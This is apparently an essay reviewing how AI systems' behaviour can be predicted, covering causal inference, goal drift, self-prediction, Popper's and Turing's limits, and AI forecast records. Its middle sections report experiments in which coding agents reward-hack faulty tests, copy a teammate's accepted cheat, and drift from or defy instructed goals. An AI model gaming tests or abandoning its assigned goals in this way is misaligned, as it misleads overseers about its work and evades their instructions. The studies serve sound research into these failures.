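The argument begins with assumptions that favour the observer. The system has accurate beliefs about what each of its decisions leads to in its original setting. It always picks the decision with the highest expected utility according to its world model, and the observer knows its utility function. The system has also tried every decision often enough for the observer to see the results. In a new setting, the system is "weakly predictable" if the observer can rule out at least one decision, and "strongly predictable" if the observer can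 rule out all but one.

Their main example is an AI that chooses between treatment 0 and treatment 1 for a disease. Blood pressure, which also affects the disease, has two levels, 0 and 1. There are five equally common types of patient, but nobody can see which type a patient is. Doctors then want to use the AI for patients who also take a second drug, which holds their blood pressure at level 1. The table shows which treatments work for each type, first without the second drug and then with it, according to two models that the AI might have learned:

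| Patient type | Usual blood pressure | Works without the second drug | Works with it, model A | Works with it, model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Treatment 1 | Treatment 1 | Treatment 1 |
| 2 | 0 | Treatment 1 | Neither | Treatment 0 |
| 3 | 0 | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 | Treatment 0 |
| 4 | 1 | Both | Both | Both |
| 5 | 0 | Neither | Treatment 1 | Treatment 0 |
| **Success of treatment 0** | | 40% | 20% | 80% |
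| **Success of treatment 1** | | 60% | 80% | 40% |

Without the second drug, the two models make identical predictions, so an AI with either model would prefer treatment 1. With the drug, an AI with model A would still prefer treatment 1, by 0.8 to 0.2, but an AI with model B would switch to treatment 0, by 0.8 to 0.4. The models make the same predictions for types 1 and 4, whose blood pressure was at level 1 even without the drug. Their predictions differ for the other three types because nobody has seen those patients with their blood pressure at level 1, and observing more patients without the drug wouldn't show which model is right.

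To rule out a decision, the observer has to find an alternative that is better under every model that fits the data. Bellot and colleagues prove that this is possible exactly when the alternative's lowest success rate across those models is higher than the decision's highest. In the example, treatment 1 works for the 40 per cent of patients who were already at level 1 and could work for any share of the other 60 per cent, so its success rate with the second drug is between 0.4 and 1. By the same reasoning, the rate for treatment 0 is between 0.2 and 0.8. The ranges overlap, so the observer can't rule out either treatment.

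The AI would be easier to predict if the new setting resembled the old one. If 90 in every 100 patients had already been at level 1, and treatment 1 worked for 80 of those 90 and treatment 0 for only 30, treatment 1 would succeed at least 80 per cent of the time with the second drug. Treatment 0 would succeed at most 40 per cent of the time, even if it worked for all ten other patients, so the observer could rule it out.

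The example also shows a limit of Yudkowsky's method. The observer knows that the AI's goal is for patients to recover and has seen it choose well, but can't be sure that it will choose well in the new setting. If the AI has learned model B but model A is true, it will choose treatment 0 and cure 20 per cent of patients when it could have cured 80 per cent.

### Relaxing the assumptions

Real systems have less accurate beliefs, make worse choices and may pursue something other than what the observer measures. Bellot and colleagues calculated how some of these problems affect the medical example. Each figure below is the lowest possible advantage of one treatment over the other, measured as a difference in success rates. A figure above zero would rule out the other treatment, and −1 means nothing can be inferred from the data.

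| What the observer can assume | Treatment 1 over treatment 0 | Treatment 0 over treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|
| All the original assumptions | −0.40 | −0.80 |
| The AI's beliefs may be off by up to 0.1 | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| The AI has its own idea of health, which agrees with at least 90% of measured recoveries | −0.64 | −0.82 |
| The AI's idea of health may be unrelated to measured recovery | −1 | −1 |

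If the AI doesn't always choose the best option, the observer needs a wider margin to rule out the others. For example, an AI that can't tell apart options whose success rates differ by less than 0.1 might choose either, so the observer could no longer rule out an option that is worse by 0.05.

Small errors therefore make prediction harder, but an unknown goal or an unspecified change makes it impossible. If the AI learns that something about patients' blood pressure will change, but not what, the observer can't rule out any decision, however much old data there is.

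More varied data can help. If the AI has also learned the effects of its treatments in a trial where blood pressure was held at level 1, the observer can use that trial's results. Knowledge of how the disease works can also narrow the range. Richens and colleagues' method of recovering a world model from a policy doesn't remove the problem, because it recovers the model only for the environment in which the agent has shown its competence.

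Behaviour reveals even less about some other beliefs. Bellot and colleagues prove that any behaviour is compatible with an AI believing its decisions are fair, meaning that the expected result would have been the same if the person had belonged to a different group. An observer therefore cannot establish from behaviour alone that the system intends to be unfair. For example, a lending system might approve or reject thousands of applications without revealing what it believes would have happened if a particular woman had been a man.

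### Three ways to forecast a bread order

How to forecast a system's behaviour depends on whether it follows a fixed rule, pursues a fixed goal or might change its goal. For example, a small shop sells 100 loaves a day until roadworks close the street for a month and halve the number of customers.

If a simple program orders 100 loaves every evening, a forecaster can extrapolate that it will keep ordering 100 and that about 50 will go stale each day. This forecast is exact and doesn't require attributing a goal to the program. Someone who assumed its goal was profit would wrongly expect it to order fewer loaves.

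If the shop uses an agent that pursues profit and knows about the roadworks, past orders are a poor guide. The forecaster can infer that the agent will order fewer loaves or find new customers, and that few loaves will go stale. It is harder to predict whether the agent will order 45 loaves, or order 70 and arrange home delivery for some of them. As in the example of the drive to the airport, the forecaster can predict the waste better than the orders.

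If the shopkeeper orders the bread, they will probably do much the same as the profit-seeking agent. But they might use the quiet month to bake for a food bank, or decide to give up shopkeeping. A forecaster can still consider what the shopkeeper has been saying lately and how often people in their position change course. Suppose this gives a 90 per cent chance that the shopkeeper orders about 50 loaves and a 10 per cent chance that they close the shop and order none. The average is 45 loaves, but reporting the two possibilities separately would be more useful, because the supplier needs to know that the orders might stop.

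The first method suits two of the four test cases, the thermostat and the film recommender between rounds of training. The second suits the chess engine. The language-model agent is harder to place because its weights are fixed, but they define a rule too complicated for any forecaster to extrapolate by hand. It is usually easier to start from the goal in the agent's instructions and then ask whether the agent will keep to it.

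Extrapolation can go wrong even when the model stays the same, because the questions people ask it change. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) tested 19 models on 12 sets of dated material. Recent results predicted a model's near-term performance better than older results did, and outdated results sometimes led to particularly large errors.

### Carrying an attribution over to new cases

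If a language model has something like a belief, it should show up in the model's answers to many different questions. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested this with 500 patients who might have kidney disease. They asked each model 16 questions about every patient. Some questions were about the probability of disease, and others were about decisions, such as whether to test the patient. They inferred a single number for the model's degree of belief from some of the answers, then used it to predict the others. They did the same with the party game Werewolf, in which players try to identify the secret werewolf, and with forecasts of social science experiments.

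For highly capable models, the inferred belief put pairs of cases in the right order 80 to 95 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Smolin and Wilder then tried to predict answers for a kind of question or a subject they hadn't used to build their method. The predictions remained accurate for the most capable models but got noticeably worse for weaker ones.

This is good evidence that the intentional stance works better as models become more capable. But in the harder tests, the experimenters told the model when to act, for example by stating that missing a case was twice as bad as testing someone unnecessarily. This supplied the goal, so the forecaster had to infer only the model's belief.

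A forecaster can also predict an agent's behaviour without attributing goals or beliefs to it. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Predicting Decisions of AI Agents from Limited Interaction through Text-Tabular Modeling*, predicted whether an unfamiliar AI agent would accept an offer in a negotiation, and what it would offer next. They trained their system on games between 13 agents and tested it on 91 new ones that students had built, with up to 16 earlier games from each new agent as examples. The system looked for patterns in the offers, the conversation and the internal activity of a small language model that read the negotiation. It did better than a large language model that received the same examples and had to predict the decision directly. The test used familiar games, so the method might not work as well if the rules changed.

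### Asking the model

Asking a model what it will do would be simpler. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) had 12 models predict their own behaviour in nine evaluations. One evaluation measured how often a model gave up a correct answer when a user disagreed, in subjects from law to physics. Blandfort and Pawar tested whether a model could predict in which subjects it would do this most.

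The correlation between the models' predictions and their behaviour was 0.04, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. It rose to 0.24 when the models saw the exact questions from the evaluation. But when Blandfort and Pawar asked what "capable AI agents in general" would do with those questions, the answers predicted each model's behaviour about as well, with a correlation of 0.28. The average measured behaviour of the other models was a much better predictor, with a correlation of 0.53.

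The models' self-descriptions therefore seem to draw mostly on a general picture of AI assistants. Models also predicted less harmful behaviour for themselves than for AI agents in general. Frontier models were not detectably better at describing themselves. Training models on records of their own behaviour helped in narrow cases, but it also changed that behaviour, so the models were partly describing how they used to behave.

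The behaviour of other models is a useful starting point for predicting how a model will behave, but it is least reliable when models differ widely. In one evaluation of whether agents follow a company's policies, the correlation between a model's behaviour and that of other models was −0.09. In such cases a forecaster has to test the model itself, preferably in conditions close to those of actual use.

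### Whether agents keep their goals

A test at the start of a long task might not predict what an agent does at the end. "Goal drift" is the tendency to move away from the original goal over time. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured it with a simulated investment fund. The agent's goal might be to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in, while it received emails and news articles that favoured profit. An agent that put 80 per cent of its budget into suitable companies without this pressure and 60 per cent with it would have a drift score of 0.2. All four models drifted to some extent, although the best kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens when the instructions were emphatic.

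Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, found almost no drift over 30 steps of the same simulation in any model except the older GPT-4o mini. They then had the newer models take over a fund that GPT-4o mini had been running and gave them a record of its drift. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly continued the drift, while GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the original goal.

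An apparent change of goal can also come from a preference that was there all along. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (Saebo, Gibson and colleagues, 2026), a coding agent was instructed to skip a security check to save time, while comments in the code contained arguments for the check. GPT-5 mini followed the instructions at first, but by the ninth of twelve tasks it was disobeying them in every run. When the instructions required the check and the comments contained arguments for speed, it hardly drifted. A forecaster could have predicted which instructions GPT-5 mini would drop by also attributing to it a preference for security, but not from the instructed goal alone. Such preferences have to be established for each model, since Grok Code Fast 1 drifted away from protecting privacy under similar pressure.

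Long tasks don't seem to make agents drift from their goals by themselves. *3D GameDev Arena* (2026) had agents build video games from scratch, which took hours and often about a thousand calls to the model. An AI reviewer judged that between 96 and 100 per cent of the sampled steps still served the task. On the largest tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol followed its original plan in only 91.4 per cent of steps during the last quarter, but all the sampled steps still served the goal. Most departures were for features approved after the agent wrote the plan. The goal was therefore a better guide than the plan to what the agent would do late in the task, at least when nobody was trying to divert it.

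### How one accepted cheat spreads

Other agents can change a model's behaviour even when its instructions and weights stay the same. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems that each had one faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions told them not to get round the tests and to report any problem they couldn't solve. An agent could cheat, for example, by writing code that recognised the faulty test and returned the answer needed to pass it.

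When agents worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. The rate was 94 per cent among agents that could see that a teammate had cheated and that the system had accepted the result, and 4 per cent among those that saw only honest work. Most of the experiments used one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, but seeing an accepted cheat also made cheating more common in every other OpenAI model that Vaid tested.

As in the medical example, at least two explanations fit the behaviour of the agents who worked alone. They may have avoided cheating because they thought it was forbidden, in which case an accepted cheat would look like permission. Or they may have been willing to cheat but had no working method, in which case a teammate's code would supply one. Watching more agents work alone wouldn't show which explanation was right, so Vaid changed what the agents could see.

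Both explanations were partly right. When lone agents read that the system would accept any code that passed the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated without seeing an example, compared with 4 of 68 agents in teams who had an empty record and no such message, which supports the permission explanation. When other lone agents saw a working cheat with no indication of its source, the number who cheated rose from 4 to 12 out of 60, which supports the explanation that agents lacked a method. Adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96 to 68 per cent, so permission mattered, but most agents still copied the cheat.

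The effect carried over to new work in some conditions. When agents who had seen an accepted cheat received a different problem in the same conversation, with no teammates' work to look at, 70 per cent of them cheated, compared with 32 per cent of agents who had seen no cheat on the first problem. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were much closer, at 39 and 32 per cent. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated on the first problem, but all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second.

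Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. This is good evidence of how it would behave on similar problems, but the result may not extend to other models in the same family or other kinds of work. Vaid cites a different experiment in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

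## Whether new ideas can be forecast

A forecaster can give the shopkeeper a 10 per cent chance of closing the shop only after thinking of that possibility. The shopkeeper might instead spend the quiet month inventing a new kind of bread, and nobody can assign a probability to that bread before someone has imagined it. The philosopher Karl Popper argued that the same problem makes much of human history unpredictable.

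### Popper's argument

Popper argued against "historicism", his name for theories, such as Marx's, that claim to predict the course of history from its laws or trends. *Can we predict the future course of history?* sets out the argument from the 1957 preface to his book *The Poverty of Historicism*. The growth of knowledge strongly influences history, and nobody can predict by scientific methods how scientific knowledge will grow. Therefore nobody can predict the course of history, there can be no theory of history comparable to theoretical physics, and historicism fails.

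The second step is decisive. Popper defends it briefly by saying that if knowledge really grows, "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". If someone in 1957 had understood exactly how the internet would work, that understanding would already have been part of the knowledge of 1957. *Popper’s Argument against Spengler’s “Historicism”* (McDonough, 2021) illustrates the argument with Thomas Malthus, who predicted mass starvation from trends in population and food supply but couldn't have known what people would later learn about growing food.

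The defence works for the full content of an idea. To predict Einstein's equations in 1900, a physicist would have had to write them down. It works less well for an outline. Mises Wire objects that people foresaw television before they could build it. The defence also doesn't rule out forecasting when a discovery will come, in which field, or what its effects will be. A government that triples its spending on battery research can reasonably expect better batteries without knowing their chemistry, and a carmaker can plan for cheaper electric cars.

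Existing knowledge also rules some discoveries out. Nobody will ever find the largest prime number, because Euclid proved that there isn't one.

The first step needs a limit too, because some of the future hardly depends on new knowledge. For example, everyone who will be 50 in 2060 is already alive. Popper accepted such a limit, and claimed only that historical developments are unpredictable to the extent that new knowledge may influence them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he thought science typically makes conditional predictions, of the form "if X happens, Y will happen". Astronomers can predict eclipses unconditionally only because the solar system is isolated and repetitive, and human societies are neither.

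With these limits, the argument is sound. It refutes any claim to know the whole course of history, but not a forecast that cancer deaths will fall.

Popper also argued, more formally, that no scientific predictor, whether a person or a machine, can predict its own future results. He concluded that no society can predict its own future knowledge. But this doesn't rule out prediction by an outsider. Even if a mathematician can't predict her own next theorem, somebody else might be able to, at least if her mind works like a program and they have a copy of it.

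### What nobody can prove about every program

Any AI program's choices can be hard to predict without running it. Deutsch, who draws heavily on Popper, goes further and argues that nobody can prove from a thinking program's initial state what it will never think, short of running it. He adds that randomness isn't the reason, since a thinking program that used random numbers would still think if a fixed formula generated them.

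The claim resembles two famous theorems about computers. The first is Turing's 1936 result on the halting problem, the problem of telling whether a program will eventually stop or run forever. Suppose somebody had a checker that always answered correctly, for every program and every input. A programmer could then write a program called Contrary, which works as follows:

1. It reads the text of some program.
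2. It asks the checker whether that program would stop if given its own text as input.
3. If the answer is "it stops", Contrary runs forever. If the answer is "it runs forever", Contrary stops.

When Contrary is given its own text as input, it runs forever if the checker outputs "stops", and it stops if the checker outputs "runs forever". The checker is wrong either way, so no such checker can exist.

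Henry Gordon Rice extended this result in 1953 to every property of what programs do that some programs have and others lack. For example, no checker can always tell whether a program will ever print the word "penguin". Such a checker would also solve the halting problem, because any program can be turned into a new one that runs the original with its printing turned off and then prints "penguin". The new program prints the word only if the original stops. The theorem doesn't cover properties of a program's text, such as having more than a hundred lines, which are easy to check.

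Both theorems rule out a method that works for every program, but they don't rule out proofs about particular programs. A programmer can prove that a chess engine will never play an illegal move, or that a coding agent without a delete command will never call one. The theorems also allow a checker that answers "don't know" in the hard cases and is right in all the others. So Deutsch's claim doesn't follow from the theorems, because thinking programs might be among those that people can prove things about.

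The theorems also assume unlimited memory. A computer with a fixed memory has finitely many states, so it must eventually stop or repeat itself, and an observer who waited long enough would see which. This makes little practical difference, because 300 bits of memory have about 10^90 possible states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

### A program that hunts for an exception

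Even a very simple program's behaviour can be hard to prove, so this difficulty is not a sign of thought. In 1742 Christian Goldbach conjectured that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, as 20 is the sum of 3 and 17. A programmer could write a dozen lines that check 4, 6, 8 and so on, print the first even number that isn't such a sum, and stop. To prove that this program will never print anything, someone would have to prove Goldbach's conjecture.

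The conjecture was still open in September 2026, when OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra proved a weaker version, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *GPT-6 Astra取得哥德巴赫猜想重大突破* (2026). In the weaker version, each of the two numbers must have an odd number of prime factors, counting repeats, but needn't be prime. For example, 20 = 8 + 12 qualifies because 8 is 2 × 2 × 2 and 12 is 2 × 2 × 3. The proof doesn't settle what the program will do, since the program accepts only primes.

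Running the program doesn't help much either. It might find an exception, but however many even numbers it checks without finding one, the next could still be an exception. Similarly, running Deutsch's thinking program shows what it has thought so far, but can't show that it will never have a particular idea.

A defender of Deutsch could reply that a proof of Goldbach's conjecture may exist even though nobody has found it, as happened with the Riemann hypothesis. A program can search for exceptions to the Riemann hypothesis too, because the hypothesis is equivalent to an inequality that can be checked for each whole number in turn. Until November 2026, nobody could prove that this search would never end. That month a proof by AI appeared and Quanta Magazine reported a human one, but the program remained just as dull as before.

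A better counterexample is a program that searches for a contradiction in the standard axioms of mathematics by deriving one consequence after another. If the axioms are consistent, the program will never find a contradiction, but Kurt Gödel's work implies that nobody can prove this from those axioms. Stronger axioms would allow a proof, though a similar program could then search them for contradictions. The program creates no ideas of its own, even though there is a deep reason why its behaviour is hard to prove.

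Unprovability is therefore not sufficient for thought. Deutsch may not have meant it to be, since he presents it as a property of a thinking program, not as a test. It doesn't seem strictly necessary either. Suppose engineers could prove that a thinking program would never think about colour, because they had removed every means of representing it. The program might still invent calculus. Deutsch would say that they had crippled it, since he wants the whole space of ideas to be open to a thinker, but it would still be able to think.

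A thinker can be creative even if someone else can predict its ideas. If somebody ran an exact copy of the program on a faster computer, they could read each new idea before the original had it, but the original would be just as creative. The condition that remains is weaker and close to Popper's. Somebody or something has to do the thinking first in order to forecast the full content of a new idea.

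### Lloyd's test for free will

People often don't know what they will decide until they have decided. In *A Turing Test for Free Will* (Lloyd, 2012), the physicist Seth Lloyd argues that this explains why they feel free, whether or not their choices are determined. The test consists of four questions that a decider asks itself:

1. Am I a decider?
2. Do I decide by a process that a computer could in principle simulate?
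3. Can I at least partly simulate my own behaviour and that of other deciders?
4. Can I predict my own decisions beforehand?

Anyone who answers yes to the first three questions and no to the fourth is likely to believe that they have free will. Lloyd thinks a thermostat fails the test because it is too simple to model itself, but that a phone's operating system probably meets the criteria. The operating system has to allocate memory to itself as well as to other programs, and it can't compute the allocation without running its algorithms.

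The proof behind the fourth question adapts the halting problem. Real deciders have limited time, so Lloyd counts a failure to answer within a time limit as a no. If a method could always predict a decider's answer within that limit, a diner could apply it to himself, learn that he will order the fish, and order the pie instead, making the prediction wrong. So any general method must sometimes take longer than the decider does.

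Lloyd also writes that predicting people's decisions takes at least as much effort on average as making them. The proof doesn't establish this, because it shows only what sometimes happens, and his own example suggests otherwise. At lunch in Santa Fe, Lloyd would study the menu at length and feel that he could choose anything, but for years he ordered the half plate of chile rellenos. His wife always knew that he would, and she didn't have to simulate his brain because she could remember the previous lunches.

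In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, Aaronson answers arguments of this kind by pointing out that an outside predictor needs only somewhat more computing power than the system it predicts. The contrary diner can't defeat a prediction that he never sees and has no time to work out. *Free Will and Physics* objects more broadly that unpredictability can't be a test of free will, because an automaton can easily be unpredictable. For example, a Geiger counter clicks unpredictably without making any decisions.

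Lloyd's test partly avoids this objection because it concerns the belief that one is free, not actual freedom, and because a Geiger counter can't model itself. But that also makes the test a poor guide to agency. A language-model agent could pass just because it predicts its own behaviour badly, like the models that misjudged when they would give in to users. Those errors had nothing to do with the halting problem, and better training might reduce them without making the models less able to act.

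### Four sources of surprise

A Geiger counter, a thunderstorm, a chess engine and an inventor can all surprise an observer, but a forecaster needs to respond to each differently.

| Source of surprise | Example | What a forecaster can do |
|---|---|---|
| Randomness | When a radioactive atom will decay | Give the odds and predict averages |
| Chaos | The weather in three weeks | Measure more precisely and update often |
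| Long computation | A chess engine's next move | Run a copy or find a shortcut |
| New concepts | A bread nobody has thought of | Leave room for outcomes not on the list |

No amount of work can improve a forecast of a random event beyond what the probabilities allow, but forecasts based on probabilities can be very accurate. Physicists can predict how many atoms in a gram of radium will decay this year, although nobody knows which ones.

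Chaotic systems follow fixed laws, but small measurement errors grow quickly. If errors double every two days, measuring a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by about 20 days, because the error takes about ten doublings to grow a thousandfold. Each further 20 days needs another thousandfold improvement.

A shorter computation can sometimes give the same result as a long one. For example, the last digit of the millionth power of 7 can be found without a million multiplications, because the last digits of the powers of 7 repeat in the order 7, 9, 3, 1. A million is a multiple of 4, so the answer is 1. Rice's theorem means that no method will find such a shortcut for every program, but a forecaster only needs one for the program being forecast.

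New concepts are the hardest case because the outcome isn't on the forecaster's list. Aaronson separates uncertainty with known odds from uncertainty that nobody can quantify, and new concepts often fall into the second group. A forecaster can still use past failures to estimate roughly how likely an unlisted outcome is. If three of their last 20 lists of possible outcomes missed what happened, 15 per cent is a sensible starting figure. That might persuade the bread supplier to keep some cash in reserve, though the supplier still wouldn't know what to spend it on.

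The last two sources overlap. For example, the new code in OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture came out of a long computation. Someone with a copy of the model might have obtained the code early by running that copy, but to everyone else it was a new concept.

### The record of AI forecasts

Most forecasts of AI progress predict when machines will be able to do something, but not how they will do it. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares 18 months of these forecasts with what happened. FrontierMath is a benchmark of hard mathematics problems with known answers, and LiveCodeBench Pro tests programming. Superforecasters are people with an unusually good record of predicting political events.

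| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score by the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score by the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| When AI will solve a problem like the Millennium Prize problems | About 2054 (median of AI researchers) | 2026 |

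Todd had expected more progress on both benchmarks than most forecasters did. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI researchers underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. But Todd's prediction of how long a software task AI could complete by the end of 2026 seems on track, and most forecasters correctly expected little effect on employment so far.

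Todd gives two reasons for the early errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, and Todd's forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd also treated a rise from 2 to 4 per cent as two points, when on the relevant scale it was a doubling, equivalent to going from 10 to 20 per cent. Popper was right to warn that a trend isn't a law, because it can change when the conditions behind it change, but that gives no reason to expect a slowdown rather than a speed-up. This trend had steepened, and the people who expected it to flatten made the larger mistake.

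The least accurate forecast is the most relevant to new ideas. Todd gave AI a 7 per cent chance of solving a problem of Millennium Prize standard by December 2027, partly because Todd thought there might be a large gap between answering hard questions with known answers and having new insights. The gap turned out to be small, at least for proofs.

Optimists have a worse record in AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), which tracks the most prominent public predictions about AI. By August 2026 it had settled five predictions, and only the one that AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 had come true. The misses included predictions that AI would make radiologists obsolete and that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Five is a small sample, and prominent predictions tend to be extreme, so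 this record is compatible with Todd's finding that most people expected too little.

### Why rates are easier than ideas, but still hard

It can be possible to predict how many discoveries a project will make without knowing which ones, much as an insurer can predict how many houses will burn down next year. If a forecaster had given each of the roughly 4,000 problems in OpenAI's project a 10 per cent chance of yielding a result, the expected total would have been about 400, not far from the actual 372 full or partial solutions. If the problems were independent, the total would fall between about 360 and 440 about 95 per cent of the time.

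But the problems weren't independent, because the same model attempted all of them. Suppose the forecaster thought the model's methods were equally likely to be weak, solving 2 per cent of the problems, or strong, solving 18 per cent. Each problem would still have a 10 per cent chance of being solved, and the expected total would still be 400. Yet the actual total would likely be about 80 or about 720, and hardly ever near 400, and one unforeseen improvement in training could determine whether it was the low figure or the high one.

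Popper's problem also applies, to a lesser degree, to forecasting the rate of discovery, because that rate depends partly on ideas about how to make discoveries, which are also hard to foresee. Forecasters can allow for this by giving wider ranges and by updating when a trend changes, as Todd did by the end of 2025. Even a rough rate is useful to a journal editor who needs to know whether to expect twice or ten times as many papers.

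AI systems may improve these forecasts. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that they now equal or beat the best people on traditional forecasting questions, such as who will win an election. It is still unclear how well this skill carries over to other kinds of question, including the conditional questions that Popper thought typical of science. To forecast the exact content of next year's best proof correctly, such a system would have to produce the proof now.
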